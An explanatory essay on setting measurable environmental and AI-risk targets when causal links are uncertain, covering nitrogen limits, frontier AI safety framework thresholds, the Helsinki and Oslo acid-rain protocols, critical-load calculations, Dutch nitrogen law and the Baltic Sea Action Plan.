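# Setting measurable targets when the causal relations behind them are uncertain

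## Goals, indicators and the causes that connect them

A measurable target is a number that a government, a company or a group of treaty partners commits to reaching, or staying below, to achieve a goal that is harder to measure. Environmental law contains many such targets. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also published limits for their own products, most of them in words rather than numbers. In both fields, people usually have to set limits before anyone fully understands how the measured quantity leads to harm.

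Suppose farmers on the shore of a lake spread nitrogen fertilizer. Rain washes some of it into the water, where algae feed on it and multiply. When the algae die, their decay uses up oxygen, and in a hot summer the fish suffocate. The water authority sets a target of at most 1 milligram of nitrogen per litre by 2030. It also decides that if any sample exceeds 1.5 milligrams per litre, farmers must stop spreading fertilizer for the rest of the season.

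People here care about the survival of the fish, which is the *end outcome*, the state of the world that a policy should secure (or prevent, as with a mass-casualty attack). The nitrogen concentration is an *indicator*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the end outcome. One milligram per litre by 2030 is a *target*, a value of the indicator to reach or keep to by a stated date. The 1.5 milligrams are a *threshold*, a value that should trigger an action when it is crossed, though a threshold can also be a level described only in words. The sequence from fertilizer to dead fish is the *causal chain*. Fertilizer is *upstream*, near the cause that people can control, and the oxygen in the water is *downstream*, near the end outcome.

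### Two judgements inside one number

To set the target at 1 milligram, the authority had to decide how many dead fish the people around the lake will accept and estimate how much nitrogen kills that many. Say biologists think the lake loses 2 per cent of its fish in a typical summer at 0.5 milligrams, 5 per cent at 1 milligram and 12 per cent at 1.5. If people accept a loss of 5 per cent, the target is 1 milligram. In general, the target is the concentration x at which h(x) = H, where h(x) is the expected loss at x and H is the largest loss that people accept. H is a value judgement, so sampling can't show that 5 per cent is acceptable and 6 is not. The curve h is a causal estimate and doesn't depend on what people prefer.

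The target can change when either the accepted loss of fish or the estimate of how many die at a given level is revised. If the anglers win the next local election and the accepted loss drops to 2 per cent, the target falls to 0.5 milligrams without any new evidence about the fish. If the accepted loss stays the same but a new study finds that 5 per cent of the fish already die at 0.7 milligrams, the target falls to 0.7. The two changes can also cancel out. If the fish prove hardier but the public accepts fewer deaths, the target can stay at 1 milligram even though both reasons for it have changed. Somebody therefore has to record changes in the reasoning, because the number alone doesn't show them.

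Goals can be revised too often. *Setting and Revising Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2016), a philosopher's account of when people should reconsider their goals, argues that goals need some stability to be useful, because people plan around them. A farmer who bought a manure tank because of the 1-milligram rule can fairly complain if the rule changes every spring. On Edvardsson Björnberg's account, people have an initial reason to reconsider a goal when their beliefs change about whether it is achievable or desirable, but whether that reason is sufficient also depends on pragmatic, moral and symbolic considerations. A discovery about the fish would presumably affect the goal's desirability, because the lake could still reach 1 milligram but doing so would no longer achieve what people wanted.

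### Where on the chain to measure

The authority could instead have restricted fertilizer sales or counted fish. Quantities early in the causal chain, such as fertilizer sales, are easy to measure, and people can act on them directly, since a farmer knows how many sacks he spread. But a tonne of fertilizer does very different damage on a slope above the shore than on a flat field far from the water, so the amount sold is only loosely related to the harm. A fish count directly measures what matters, but it drops only after the fish have died, and fish die for many reasons.

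Niemeijer and de Groot (2008), in *A conceptual framework for selecting environmental indicator sets*, work through almost this case, using a simplified example of nitrogen from Dutch cropland and the surface water beside it. They start from a common environmental reporting scheme that sorts indicators by their place on the causal chain: driving forces (fertilizer prices), pressures (fertilizer use), states (nitrogen in the water), impacts (the fish population) and society's responses (fertilizer rules). They object that agencies mostly use the scheme to arrange a report, after picking the indicators one by one on other grounds, such as whether data exist. They compare the indicators for the thinning of the ozone layer used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, with those used by the European Environment Agency, and find that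 the two sets have no indicators in common.

Niemeijer and de Groot propose mapping the causes before choosing indicators. They draw a network rather than a single chain, because at least four things besides nitrogen affect the fish: phosphorus, fine sediment, toxic substances and temperature. One way to get evidence about nitrogen is to keep counting fish and add "correction indicators", which are measurements of the other causes used only to allow for their effects. In the Dutch setting, they leave out sediment, because flat land erodes little, and temperature, because short swings don't matter over several years and long ones are slow, so only phosphorus and toxic substances need measuring. (Leaving out temperature is itself a causal guess, which researchers would have to reconsider in a study lasting decades.) The other way is to measure something earlier in the network that reflects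 only the nitrogen problem, which in their example is the nitrogen concentration in the water.

Niemeijer and de Groot argue that the choice of indicator depends on the question. Indicators of states and impacts suit someone who wants to know how serious a problem is, while indicators of pressures and responses suit someone who wants to control it. People who set a target generally want both, so they keep arguing about which kind of indicator to base it on.

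The same argument arises on a larger scale in climate policy. Hansson, Edvardsson Björnberg and Vredin Johansson (2011), in *Making Climate Policy Efficient*, point out that governments have set targets for emissions, atmospheric concentrations of greenhouse gases, and temperature. Policymakers can derive a concentration target from a temperature target, and an emissions target from a concentration target, but each step involves considerable uncertainty. The public may find a temperature target easier to understand and commit to, but it is harder to turn into instructions, partly because chance affects the resulting temperature.

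### SMART targets and rational goals

Officials who draft targets often use the SMART checklist, but what the letters stand for varies. Maxwell, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2015), in *Being smart about SMART environmental targets*, define them as specific, measurable, ambitious, realistic and time-bound. Hansson and colleagues use "accepted" for the A, and a version that Niemeijer and de Groot cite uses "achievable" for the A and "relevant" for the R. An ambitious target and an achievable one can be close to opposites, and "relevant" is the only term in the three lists that requires a connection between the number and the problem. Without it, a target requiring every farm on a lake to own a rain gauge by 2030 would largely satisfy the checklist, even though it would do nothing to protect the lake's fish.

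Maxwell and colleagues, who wrote while the United Nations was negotiating its Sustainable Development Goals, examine the politics of the SMART checklist. They agree that SMART targets hold governments to account and that they helped to guide the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they argue that this was an easy case because the benefits were clear and fell on everyone. Where interests clash, negotiators look for "wiggle room". They can leave the definition vague, as in a 1995 fishing agreement that requires states to minimize the accidental catch of other species "to the extent practicable". They can choose something that nobody knows how to measure well, such as the rate of biodiversity loss. Or they can agree on a figure so high that no one expects to reach it. In 2002 the parties to the Ramsar Convention on wetlands aimed for 250 million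 hectares of protected wetland by 2010; by December 2014 they had a little over 208 million.

They argue that more quantification won't fix this, because vagueness serves a political purpose. They would focus on how parties negotiate, and they cite a fishery in southeastern Australia where testing strategies in a shared model cut the time needed to agree from several weeks to a few days. The objection is reasonable, but the wetlands example also supports numerical targets. Without one, nobody could say that the parties were still some 40 million hectares short four years after the deadline.

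Maxwell and colleagues' most useful example for the question of causal knowledge is the promise governments made under the Convention on Biological Diversity to protect 17 per cent of the world's land by 2020. The target is specific, measurable and dated, but they say it was a negotiated compromise rather than a product of the best available scientific advice.

Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, offer a more careful list. People normally set goals in order to achieve them, so they count a goal as rational to the degree that setting it helps to bring it about. Four properties contribute: the goal should be precise, evaluable (people can tell how close they are), approachable (people can get nearer to it, even if they never reach it) and motivating. These properties come in degrees and can conflict. "Living lakes" may motivate people who would be unmoved by a target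 in milligrams per litre, but it is too vague to plan a spring sowing by. Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, suggests pairing a broad, motivating goal with precise sub-goals that people can act on. Her example is the United Nations goal of improving maternal health, with its sub-goal of cutting the maternal mortality ratio by three quarters.

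None of the four conditions concerns whether reaching the goal does any good beyond the goal itself. That is reasonable when people want the goal for its own sake, but a nitrogen limit is a means to something else. A target can therefore be more precise than the knowledge behind it. If studies of the lake placed the 5 per cent loss anywhere between 0.6 and 1.8 milligrams, the authority could still write 1.0 into its rules and measure it to the second decimal place, and readers of the rule wouldn't see how wide the range was.

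Edvardsson Björnberg supplies the missing condition in her discussion of sub-goals, where she says that achieving a sub-goal should in some way contribute to the main goal. She imagines a police department that wants to solve more violent crimes and adopts the sub-goal of raising the percentage of sex crimes it solves. To do this, the department removes from its list every sex crime it has not solved within three weeks. This raises the percentage, but the police have not solved any more crimes.

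This is close to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, it holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This happens because the target changes what causes the measure to move. The share of solved cases was informative as long as it depended mainly on detective work. Once careers depend on the share, people look for other ways to raise it, and the easiest may not involve solving crimes at all. At the lake, a farmer who knows that the authority takes its samples in July can spread his fertilizer in August without breaking any rule.

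### Meeting a target and causing the result

If the lake does reach 1 milligram in 2030, the authority may have had little to do with it. Perhaps fertilizer became expensive, or less of it washed off the fields during a run of dry years. The lake can also miss its target despite a good rule if several years are wet. *Attribution* means establishing how much of an observed change a particular cause produced. It requires a *baseline*, the situation or rate of change against which one measures the effect. Here the baseline is the nitrogen level the lake would have had in 2030 without the rule, which nobody can measure directly.

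Hansson and colleagues discuss the problem for voluntary agreements, in which companies promise to pollute less than the law allows. They take three questions from the OECD: whether the agreement set its targets at an appropriate level, whether the companies met them, and how much the agreement contributed. Checking the companies' performance is comparatively easy, though their own figures may differ from official ones. To measure the agreement's contribution, an evaluator has to know what the companies would have done anyway, and the companies know much more about that than the evaluator does. The OECD reviewed a number of case studies and concluded that other factors explained most of the environmental improvement.

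Hansson and colleagues recommend studying the causal chain link by link. Their example is a campaign that tells companies how flying harms the climate. Nobody will ever detect the campaign's effect in the climate itself, because volcanic eruptions and many other influences mask it. Researchers can, however, find out whether the campaign led companies to fly less, if they allow for other factors such as air fares and better video-conferencing. They then have to rely on climate models to link fewer flights to less warming. This is probably the best one can do, but the last part of the evaluation depends on the same sort of causal knowledge that went into the target, and if that knowledge is wrong, the evaluation will not reveal the error.

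### False alarms and misses

A threshold can produce false alarms, where the indicator crosses it but no harm follows, and misses, where harm occurs while the indicator is still on the safe side. Suppose that 20 of 100 lakes are going to lose their fish. With the threshold at 1 milligram, 14 of those 20 lie above it, as do 10 of the 80 healthy lakes, so there are 6 misses and 10 false alarms. If the authority lowers the threshold to 0.7 milligrams, 19 of the 20 lie above it, along with 35 healthy lakes, so misses fall to 1 and false alarms rise to 35.

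The 0.3 milligrams between the two settings are a *safety margin*, the amount by which people make a limit stricter than their best estimate because the estimate may be wrong. In this example the margin prevents five misses and adds twenty-five false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a lake of dead fish is more than five times as bad as a needless ban on spreading. Biologists can count the misses and false alarms, but they cannot determine how much worse one is than the other. To reduce both errors at once, the authority would need a better indicator, perhaps the oxygen near the lake bottom, or better knowledge of which lakes are sensitive.

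### Thresholds for AI models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, publish their limits in documents called frontier AI safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI issued the first ones in late 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. By June 2025 more than a dozen firms had a framework, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it was describing its own members' practice. Most frameworks use *capability thresholds*, which are described levels of ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards.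 One example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable before deploying the model or training it further. The Forum argues that this keeps developers from paying for safeguards too early or adding them too late, but that holds only if their tests detect the ability in time.

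The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds and three other kinds, which differ in how closely they relate to harm. A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a model. It is easy to measure, and legislators have written some into law, but better algorithms can produce dangerous abilities with less computation, so it may miss small harmful models and flag large harmless ones. An outcome threshold specifies an intolerable result and scenarios in which somebody uses a model to cause it, and the developer tests whether its model would uniquely enable those scenarios. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators use such limits, including a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and have long records of failures to work from. AI developers have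 no such record, so the Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise for now. Some researchers would calculate capability thresholds from risk thresholds.

Choosing a baseline is also difficult. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in June 2025 Anthropic compared a model's risk before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon looked at what a model adds to the tools already available. This second measure, often called *uplift*, is how much better people do at a task with the model than with whatever they would otherwise have used. Relying on it can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten models in a row each raised the chance of an attack by 5 per cent over the level before, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would raise it by 63 per cent. A fixed baseline avoids this but can put a careful developer at a disadvantage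 when its competitors are less careful. The Forum does not settle which baseline to use. It also says that how much risk is acceptable is not a technical question and that settling it requires public discussion.

Four questions are worth asking about any such limit, whether it concerns nitrogen or pathogens. What do people measure? What links that quantity to the harm, and how well do they understand the link? How did they use that understanding to arrive at this particular number or level? When the knowledge or the values changed, who revised the limit, and how? Acid rain is a good first example because European governments tried to work out their limits from what lakes and forests could tolerate.

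## Acid rain and nitrogen in Europe: limits derived from what ecosystems tolerate

Power stations that burn coal and oil emit sulphur dioxide, which comes down as acid, often in another country. Scientists began to connect emissions on the European continent with acid lakes in Scandinavia in the 1960s, but several governments doubted the connection until new studies confirmed it between 1972 and 1977 (Isaksen, 2018, *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*). In 1979, European and North American countries signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which contained general principles but no figures. Later protocols added the figures. These were additional treaties that each country could choose whether to join.

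### A flat cut of 30 per cent

In July 1985, 21 states signed the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1985), known as the Helsinki Protocol. They promised to cut their yearly sulphur emissions "or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30 per cent from the 1980 level by 1993. A country could therefore meet the target by reducing either its total emissions or the amount that crossed its borders.

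The treaty does not connect the 30 per cent cut to any estimate of how much acid a lake or forest can tolerate. The closest thing to a reason is a line in the preamble noting that a number of countries had already decided to cut by that amount and date. A flat cut was easy to negotiate because countries did not have to agree on the biology, and checking it took only two emission totals per country.

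The effect of a 30 per cent cut on living things was much harder to predict. A forest that receives 25 kilograms of sulphur per hectare per year but can tolerate only 5 would still receive 17.5 if every country upwind cut its emissions by 30 per cent, and it would go on acidifying. Another forest, on chalky soil, might receive 10 kilograms and tolerate 40, so the same cut would do nothing for its trees. The negotiators knew that 30 per cent might not be enough, and in a separate article of the agreement they recognized that each country needed to study whether environmental conditions called for further reductions.

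### Whether the protocol lowered emissions

The countries that ratified the protocol made significant cuts in emissions, but Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, found no discernible effect of the protocol itself. They studied 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994 and tried to account for other influences on emissions and for the fact that countries had chosen whether to join.

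Both findings can be true. Suppose ten countries are switching from coal to gas and will cut their sulphur emissions by 35 per cent with or without a treaty, while ten others plan no cuts. The first ten sign a treaty that requires a 30 per cent cut, since they will exceed that anyway. By 1993 the members have cut emissions by 35 per cent and the others have cut nothing. Every member has complied, but the treaty has not reduced emissions. The line in the Helsinki preamble suggests that at least some of the signatories were in this position.

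Britain never signed the protocol. But according to Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, the minister William Waldegrave told members four days before the Helsinki meeting that the government aimed to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by the end of the 1990s. This was the same percentage as in the protocol, with a later deadline. If a researcher uses Britain to represent a world without the protocol, the comparison therefore already includes some of the general pressure to cut sulphur.

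Other researchers have reached different answers. *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007) estimates, from data on 30 European countries between 1960 and 2002, that the Helsinki Protocol lowered emissions by about 3 per cent a year. Aakvik and Tjøtta compared the shift in the yearly percentage change in emissions when a country joined with the shift in countries that stayed out. To see how easily chance could produce such a figure, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times with imaginary protocols assigned to countries and years at random. Isaksen reports that the effect was no longer significant in the version they published in 2011.

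Isaksen herself found a large effect. For each ratifying country, she built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of countries outside the protocol that closely matched the ratifying country's earlier emissions. Her data covered the whole world from 1970, so she could use countries that European air policy had hardly affected. On average, emissions in the ratifying countries were 23 per cent below their synthetic controls after five years and 22 per cent below after ten.

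The result depends heavily on the start year. Isaksen measures the effect from 1980, the protocol's baseline year. When she measures it from 1987, the year the protocol took effect, the estimate becomes small and insignificant. With the 1980 start, the whole gap had opened by 1985, when governments were only just signing. Isaksen attributes this to anticipation, since the 1979 Convention was mainly about sulphur and governments that expected a 1980 baseline had a reason to start cutting emissions early. She also mentions the alternative, that countries whose emissions were already falling were more inclined to ratify. France, for example, was opening nuclear power stations in those years for reasons that had little to do with acid rain.

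Her study is probably better evidence that a decade of negotiation had an effect than that the 30 per cent figure did. It also leaves out Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, which were among the largest sources of sulphur in Europe but where political upheaval would have obscured any effect of a treaty. The long-term decline in emissions is not in doubt. *A probe into the acid deposition mitigation path in China* reports that sulphur dioxide emissions in Europe and the United States have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1980, and attributes the fall to both policy and slower economic growth.

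### From equal cuts to critical loads

In June 1994, governments adopted a successor in Oslo, the *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994), or Oslo Protocol. This time they started from the damage pollution does, using the *critical load*. They defined this as an estimate of the exposure to a pollutant below which significant harm to specified sensitive parts of the environment does not occur, "according to present knowledge". Governments had already introduced the idea in their 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides (Sands and Galizzi, 2012).

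The definition leaves people to decide which parts of the environment count, since a load that protects spruce roots may not protect trout, and how much harm is significant. These are judgements about acceptable loss, like the 5 per cent of fish in the lake example, but the resulting figure looks like a measurement. Because the definition refers to present knowledge, new research can also change a critical load even if the soil stays the same.

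The parties' long-term aim was to reduce sulphur deposition to the critical loads, though only "as far as possible, without entailing excessive costs". As a first step, each country accepted a ceiling on its yearly emissions. Aakvik and Tjøtta list the dates of the ceilings as 2000, 2005 and 2010. The ceilings differed between countries and required an average cut of about half from 1980 levels.

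### Calculating the load for a forest soil

Sverdrup and De Vries explain the usual calculation in *Calculating critical loads for acidity with the simple mass balance method*. The modeller adds up everything that neutralizes acid in the soil, subtracts what the soil loses, and calculates how much acid the remainder can neutralize year after year.

A soil's main defence against acid is its supply of base cations, which are positively charged particles of calcium, magnesium and potassium. Some arrive with dust and rain, and weathering rock releases others. Trees take some up, and the soil loses these for good when loggers remove the wood. Suppose a hectare of forest gains 300 equivalents a year from the air and 500 from weathering, and loses 200 to the trees. (An equivalent is one mole of electric charge, a convenient unit because charges have to balance.) The remaining 600 equivalents wash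 out of the soil with the water.

Sulphur washes out as sulphate, which has a negative charge and must take an equal positive charge with it. The 600 equivalents of base cations can accompany 600 equivalents of sulphate. If more sulphate comes down, the acid dissolves aluminium from the soil minerals, and the aluminium accompanies the excess sulphate. Dissolved aluminium can damage fine roots, particularly where calcium and magnesium are scarce, so the modeller has to decide how much aluminium to tolerate.

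The standard choice has been a ratio of about 1, meaning one particle of aluminium for each base cation. If every base cation has two charges, the 600 equivalents amount to 300 moles. The water may then also contain 300 moles of aluminium, and since aluminium has three charges, this adds 900 equivalents. The soil can therefore take 600 + 900 = 1,500 equivalents of acid a year, which is 24 kilograms of sulphur per hectare. In the usual form of the equation:

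critical load = deposition of base cations + weathering − uptake − tolerable leaching of alkalinity

1,500 = 300 + 500 − 200 − (−900)

Alkalinity is the capacity to neutralize acid. The last term is negative because water with a lot of dissolved aluminium has negative alkalinity, so subtracting it raises the load. If we leave out nitrogen and some smaller terms, the load is L × (1 + 1.5/r), where L is the amount of base cations left over after uptake and r is the lowest acceptable ratio of base cations to aluminium.

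| What the modeller assumes | Critical load (equivalents per hectare per year) | In kilograms of sulphur |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1 | 1,500 | 24.0 |
| Ratio of 2, more cautious | 1,050 | 16.8 |
| Ratio of 0.5, less cautious | 2,400 | 38.4 |
| No net loss of alkalinity | 600 | 9.6 |
| Ratio of 1, but weathering of 250 instead of 500 | 875 | 14.0 |

The same hectare can have a critical load of 10 kilograms or 38, depending on the criterion. The result also depends on the weathering rate. Sverdrup and De Vries call the model very simple to apply and say the main difficulty is finding reasonable values for inputs such as this rate, because weathering is slow and hard to observe. Bosman, Remacle and Carnol (2001) note that researchers without measurements from their own country can use recommended default values, but that these are given as ranges, so each researcher has to choose a value, and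 that the defaults don't always fit the site.

For some soils, no cut in sulphur would be enough. *Calculation of critical loads for acid deposition* applies a mass balance to Swedish soils and finds a critical load below zero for the most sensitive of them, because forest growth acidifies the soil under the forestry practices of the time. In the balance described above, this happens when trees take up more base cations than air and rock supply. Foresters could reduce this loss by leaving more of each felled tree in the forest, but it is outside the reach of a treaty on power stations.

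### How good the evidence for the ratio was

The ratio of 1 drew heavily on laboratory experiments on seedlings grown in solutions with different amounts of aluminium. A mature spruce in real soil has a much larger root system and grows among fungi and organic matter that may change how it responds to aluminium. Lokke, Bak and colleagues (1996), in *Critical loads of acidic deposition for forest soils*, were among the first of several groups to doubt that the ratio was a valid sign of harm to forests, because nobody had demonstrated the relationship in mature trees in the field.

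One reply is that the damage may be hard to see. Aluminium acts on fine roots underground, and a tree with fewer fine roots can look healthy for years, until a drought or a storm. The method also assumes a steady state, so it calculates how much acid a soil can take indefinitely. A soil with a large stock of base cations can receive more than this critical load for decades before the stock runs down. Healthy trees on an overloaded soil are therefore weak evidence against the method. But this reply also makes the method hard to refute, since almost any healthy forest could be one that will decline later.

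In *Critical loads of acidity for forest soils and relationship to forest decline*, Akselsson, Ardö and Sverdrup (2004), the last of whom was one of the two researchers who set out the mass balance method, looked for the relationship where it ought to have been visible. They studied the Czech part of the "Black Triangle", a heavily polluted region on the borders of Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland that had lost whole hillsides of spruce. They calculated that deposition exceeded the critical load in 75 per cent of the forest area, but found only an insignificant tendency towards more damage where the excess was high. They still concluded that the excess was probably a contributing factor. That is a generous reading of the result, though with so much of the forest over the limit, there was little unpolluted forest for comparison.

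Some critics proposed other criteria: keeping a minimum share of base cations on the soil particles, limiting how much alkalinity the soil loses, or preserving the soil's stock of aluminium compounds. This gave little support to people who thought the acid rain limits too strict, because a different criterion can make a limit stricter still. In the worked example, a rule of no net loss of alkalinity cuts the critical load from 24 kilograms to 9.6. When the evidence for a criterion is poor, the limit based on it may be too strict or too lenient.

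### The forests that did not die

In the late 1970s and early 1980s Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at Göttingen, also used the theory of aluminium and roots to make a much bolder claim. He argued that acid rain was releasing aluminium in forest soils and killing the trees' roots. West German newspapers and politicians took up the idea under the name *Waldsterben*, the death of the forest, and some forecasters predicted that the country's forests would die within a few years.

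The expected general dieback of Europe's forests did not happen, though many trees died in the Black Triangle and on some exposed ridges, where concentrations of sulphur dioxide were high enough to harm the needles directly. Elsewhere, crowns thinned in some years and recovered in others. Forest inventories showed that Europe's trees overall were growing faster than before, partly because nitrogen from the air was fertilizing them.

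Government action may have prevented the damage forecast for the long run, since sulphur emissions fell steeply and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. It can't explain why the forecasts that allowed only a few years failed, because those years passed before most of the cuts had taken effect. Forecasters seem to have inferred a much larger causal claim from a narrow one. Acid can release aluminium, and aluminium can injure roots, but it doesn't follow that forests across a continent will die by a certain date.

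The failure weakened the case for critical loads less than one might expect. Fish had plainly disappeared from acid lakes in Scandinavia, which was a separate and better reason to cut sulphur. Negotiators could also use critical loads to decide where cuts would do the most good without believing that every forest above its load was about to die.

### Closing 60 per cent of the gap

In the most sensitive regions, deposition in 1990 was so far above the critical load that no government would promise to bring it down to that level quickly. Negotiators therefore worked with a *gap closure*, asking what it would take to remove a fixed share of the difference between 1990 deposition and the critical load. In the Oslo Protocol that share is at least 60 per cent.

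Take again the forest that receives 25 kilograms of sulphur and can stand 5. The gap is 20 kilograms, and 60 per cent of this is 12, so the target is 25 − 12 = 13. Now suppose that better data on weathering raise the critical load to 8. The gap shrinks to 17, of which 60 per cent is 10.2, and the target becomes 14.8. In general, with deposition D, critical load C and gap closure g, the target is

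T = D − g × (D − C)

The formula shows how much the rule reduces the effect of scientific error on the target. The critical load rose by 3 kilograms, or 60 per cent, but the target rose by only 1.8 kilograms, or 14 per cent. The choice of g, a judgement about cost and urgency, affects the target at least as much. If the parties had settled for 50 per cent instead of 60, the original target would have been 15 kilograms rather than 13, a bigger change than the new data produced.

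It also meant that a mistake about soil chemistry was unlikely to make anyone cut too much in the first round. Suppose the experts had been badly wrong and the forest could tolerate 12 kilograms instead of 5. At 13 kilograms it would still be receiving slightly too much, so it would have needed all of the cuts. An error in the other direction would do more harm. If the true load were 2, the forest would stay far above it at 13 kilograms, but it would also have stayed above it under a target based on the correct figure (11.2 kilograms). The precise value of the critical load matters much more as deposition gets close to it.

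To turn a forest's deposition target into national emission cuts, modellers needed to know how much of the sulphur falling there came from each country. The monitoring programme under the Convention, EMEP, calculated "sulphur budgets", tables of how much each area's emissions contribute to deposition in every other area. Suppose that, of the 25 kilograms, 15 come from country A and 10 from country B. To get down to 13, the two must remove 12 kilograms between them. Under a flat rule, both would cut by 48 per cent. But if A has old coal plants that are cheap to clean up and B has already fitted filters, it costs less for A to cut by 80 per cent and B by nothing. Modellers used computers to look for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet the deposition targets everywhere in Europe.

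This is why the Oslo ceilings differ so much, and why each depends on several uncertain inputs: the emission figures, the weather in the transport model, the weathering rates, the aluminium ratio and the cost estimates. Governments therefore needed a way to correct the ceilings if these inputs proved wrong. The Helsinki Protocol had left almost no room for scientific error, because its number was not based on a scientific claim.

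The parties to the treaty agreed to review their obligations regularly in the light of the best available science, including new assessments of critical loads, and to start negotiating further cuts within a year of finishing the first review. They also foresaw that some countries would accept weaker ceilings than the model had assigned them. Such a country "shall make every effort to undertake revised obligations", which is not a strong duty. If soil scientists discovered that forests were twice as sensitive as they had thought, the ceilings would not change until governments had negotiated new ones.

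The parties were to complete the first review in 1997, but the protocol did not take effect until August 1998. Governments revised the sulphur limits mostly through a new protocol, adopted in Gothenburg a year later. It covered sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds together, because nitrogen also acidifies soils and some of the same gases contribute to ground-level ozone. As Isaksen notes, it again set national ceilings on the basis of cost-effectiveness.

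### Nitrogen in Dutch law

As sulphur declined, nitrogen became the larger problem. It reaches ecosystems as nitrogen oxides from engines and power stations and as ammonia from manure. Because nitrogen is a fertilizer, it does harm even where the soil can neutralize the acid. On heaths and in dune meadows, grasses that thrive on nitrogen crowd out plants adapted to poor soil. Scientists derive critical loads for this damage from field observations and experiments in which plant species disappear as deposition rises. This evidence is more direct than that for the aluminium ratio because researchers can count the plants.

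The Netherlands has dense livestock farming beside small nature reserves, many of which belong to Natura 2000, the European Union's network of protected sites. From 2015 Dutch authorities granted permits for farms, roads and building projects under a national nitrogen programme that let them count on reductions expected from future measures. In May 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled that this violated European law because the authorities could not be certain of those reductions when they granted the permits. The ruling halted many projects.

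The Dutch parliament responded with a law that took effect in 2021. It required nitrogen deposition to be below the critical load on at least 40 per cent of the nitrogen-sensitive land in Natura 2000 areas by 2025, 50 per cent by 2030 and 74 per cent by 2035. The Oslo Protocol had treated the critical load as a distant aim and a basis for negotiation, whereas the Dutch law uses it to determine whether each hectare counts towards a statutory target.

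This makes a revision of the science much more consequential. Suppose a heath receives 1,100 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year and counts towards the target because its critical value is 1,200. If ecologists then find that heather suffers at lower levels and set the value at 1,050, the heath stops counting, although it receives no more nitrogen than before. European experts working under the Convention published revised critical values for nitrogen in 2022, and Dutch researchers used them to recalculate the national values in 2023. Some habitats turned out to be more sensitive than the old values implied and others less so. The target was meant to protect the plants, and keeping outdated values would have hidden how they were doing, even though opponents could complain that the revision changed the target.

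The all-or-nothing count has another weakness. If deposition on a badly overloaded bog falls from 2,000 moles to 1,300, the bog may benefit a great deal, but if its critical value is 500, the improvement adds nothing to the national percentage. A minister who wants to reach 50 per cent cheaply would concentrate on land just above its critical value and neglect the bog. This is another example of Goodhart's law, which can take effect without anyone being dishonest.

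Greenpeace took the Dutch state to court over the slow progress. In January 2025 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the state was acting unlawfully and ordered it to bring half of the nitrogen-sensitive area below the critical value by the end of 2030, the target already set in law. The court also ordered the state to give priority to the most vulnerable habitats, which reduces the incentive to start with the hectares that are easiest to bring below that value.

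By then the governing coalition formed in 2024 wanted to take the critical value out of the law and set targets for emissions instead. The argument is the same as for limiting fertilizer sales at the lake instead of counting fish. Farmers control their own ammonia emissions, but not the nitrogen that drifts onto a heath from traffic or from Germany and Belgium. Estimates for a single hectare are also much less certain than national totals, and an emission target would not change when ecologists revised a critical value.

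As with the fertilizer, the damage depends on the place, so the Netherlands could meet a national emission target through cuts far from the vulnerable sites. European law also requires member states to prevent protected sites from deteriorating, so judges would still ask about those sites whatever target the Dutch parliament chose. An emission target is therefore easier to defend if it is calculated from the critical values of particular places and recalculated when those values change. In 1994 the Oslo negotiators took the first of these steps for sulphur, setting binding emission ceilings and justifying them by critical loads.

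## The Baltic Sea: nutrient ceilings recalculated with a new model

The Baltic is a shallow, brackish, almost enclosed sea bordered by nine countries. Rivers carry nitrogen and phosphorus into it from sewage and farmland, and more nitrogen comes from the air. As in the lake example, these nutrients feed algae whose decay uses up oxygen. This over-fertilization, or *eutrophication*, has clouded the water, fed summer blooms of cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria, also called blue-green algae) and left large parts of the deep sea floor without animals.

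The nine countries and the European Union cooperate through the Baltic Marine Environment Protection Commission (HELCOM). In November 2007 their ministers adopted the Baltic Sea Action Plan, which aimed to reverse the sea's degradation by 2021. Like the negotiators who used critical loads for acid rain, HELCOM started from the condition of the ecosystem and worked back to the pollution.

### From clear water to tonnes per country

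The goal is a Baltic Sea "unaffected by eutrophication". HELCOM's *Towards a Baltic Sea unaffected by eutrophication* (2007), a background paper by the secretariat for the ministers, divided this goal into five objectives, including clear water and natural oxygen levels, and assigned indicators to each. The main indicator was Secchi depth, the depth at which a white disc lowered into the water disappears from view. Water clarity reflects several effects of eutrophication, and people have measured it in the Baltic for more than a hundred years.

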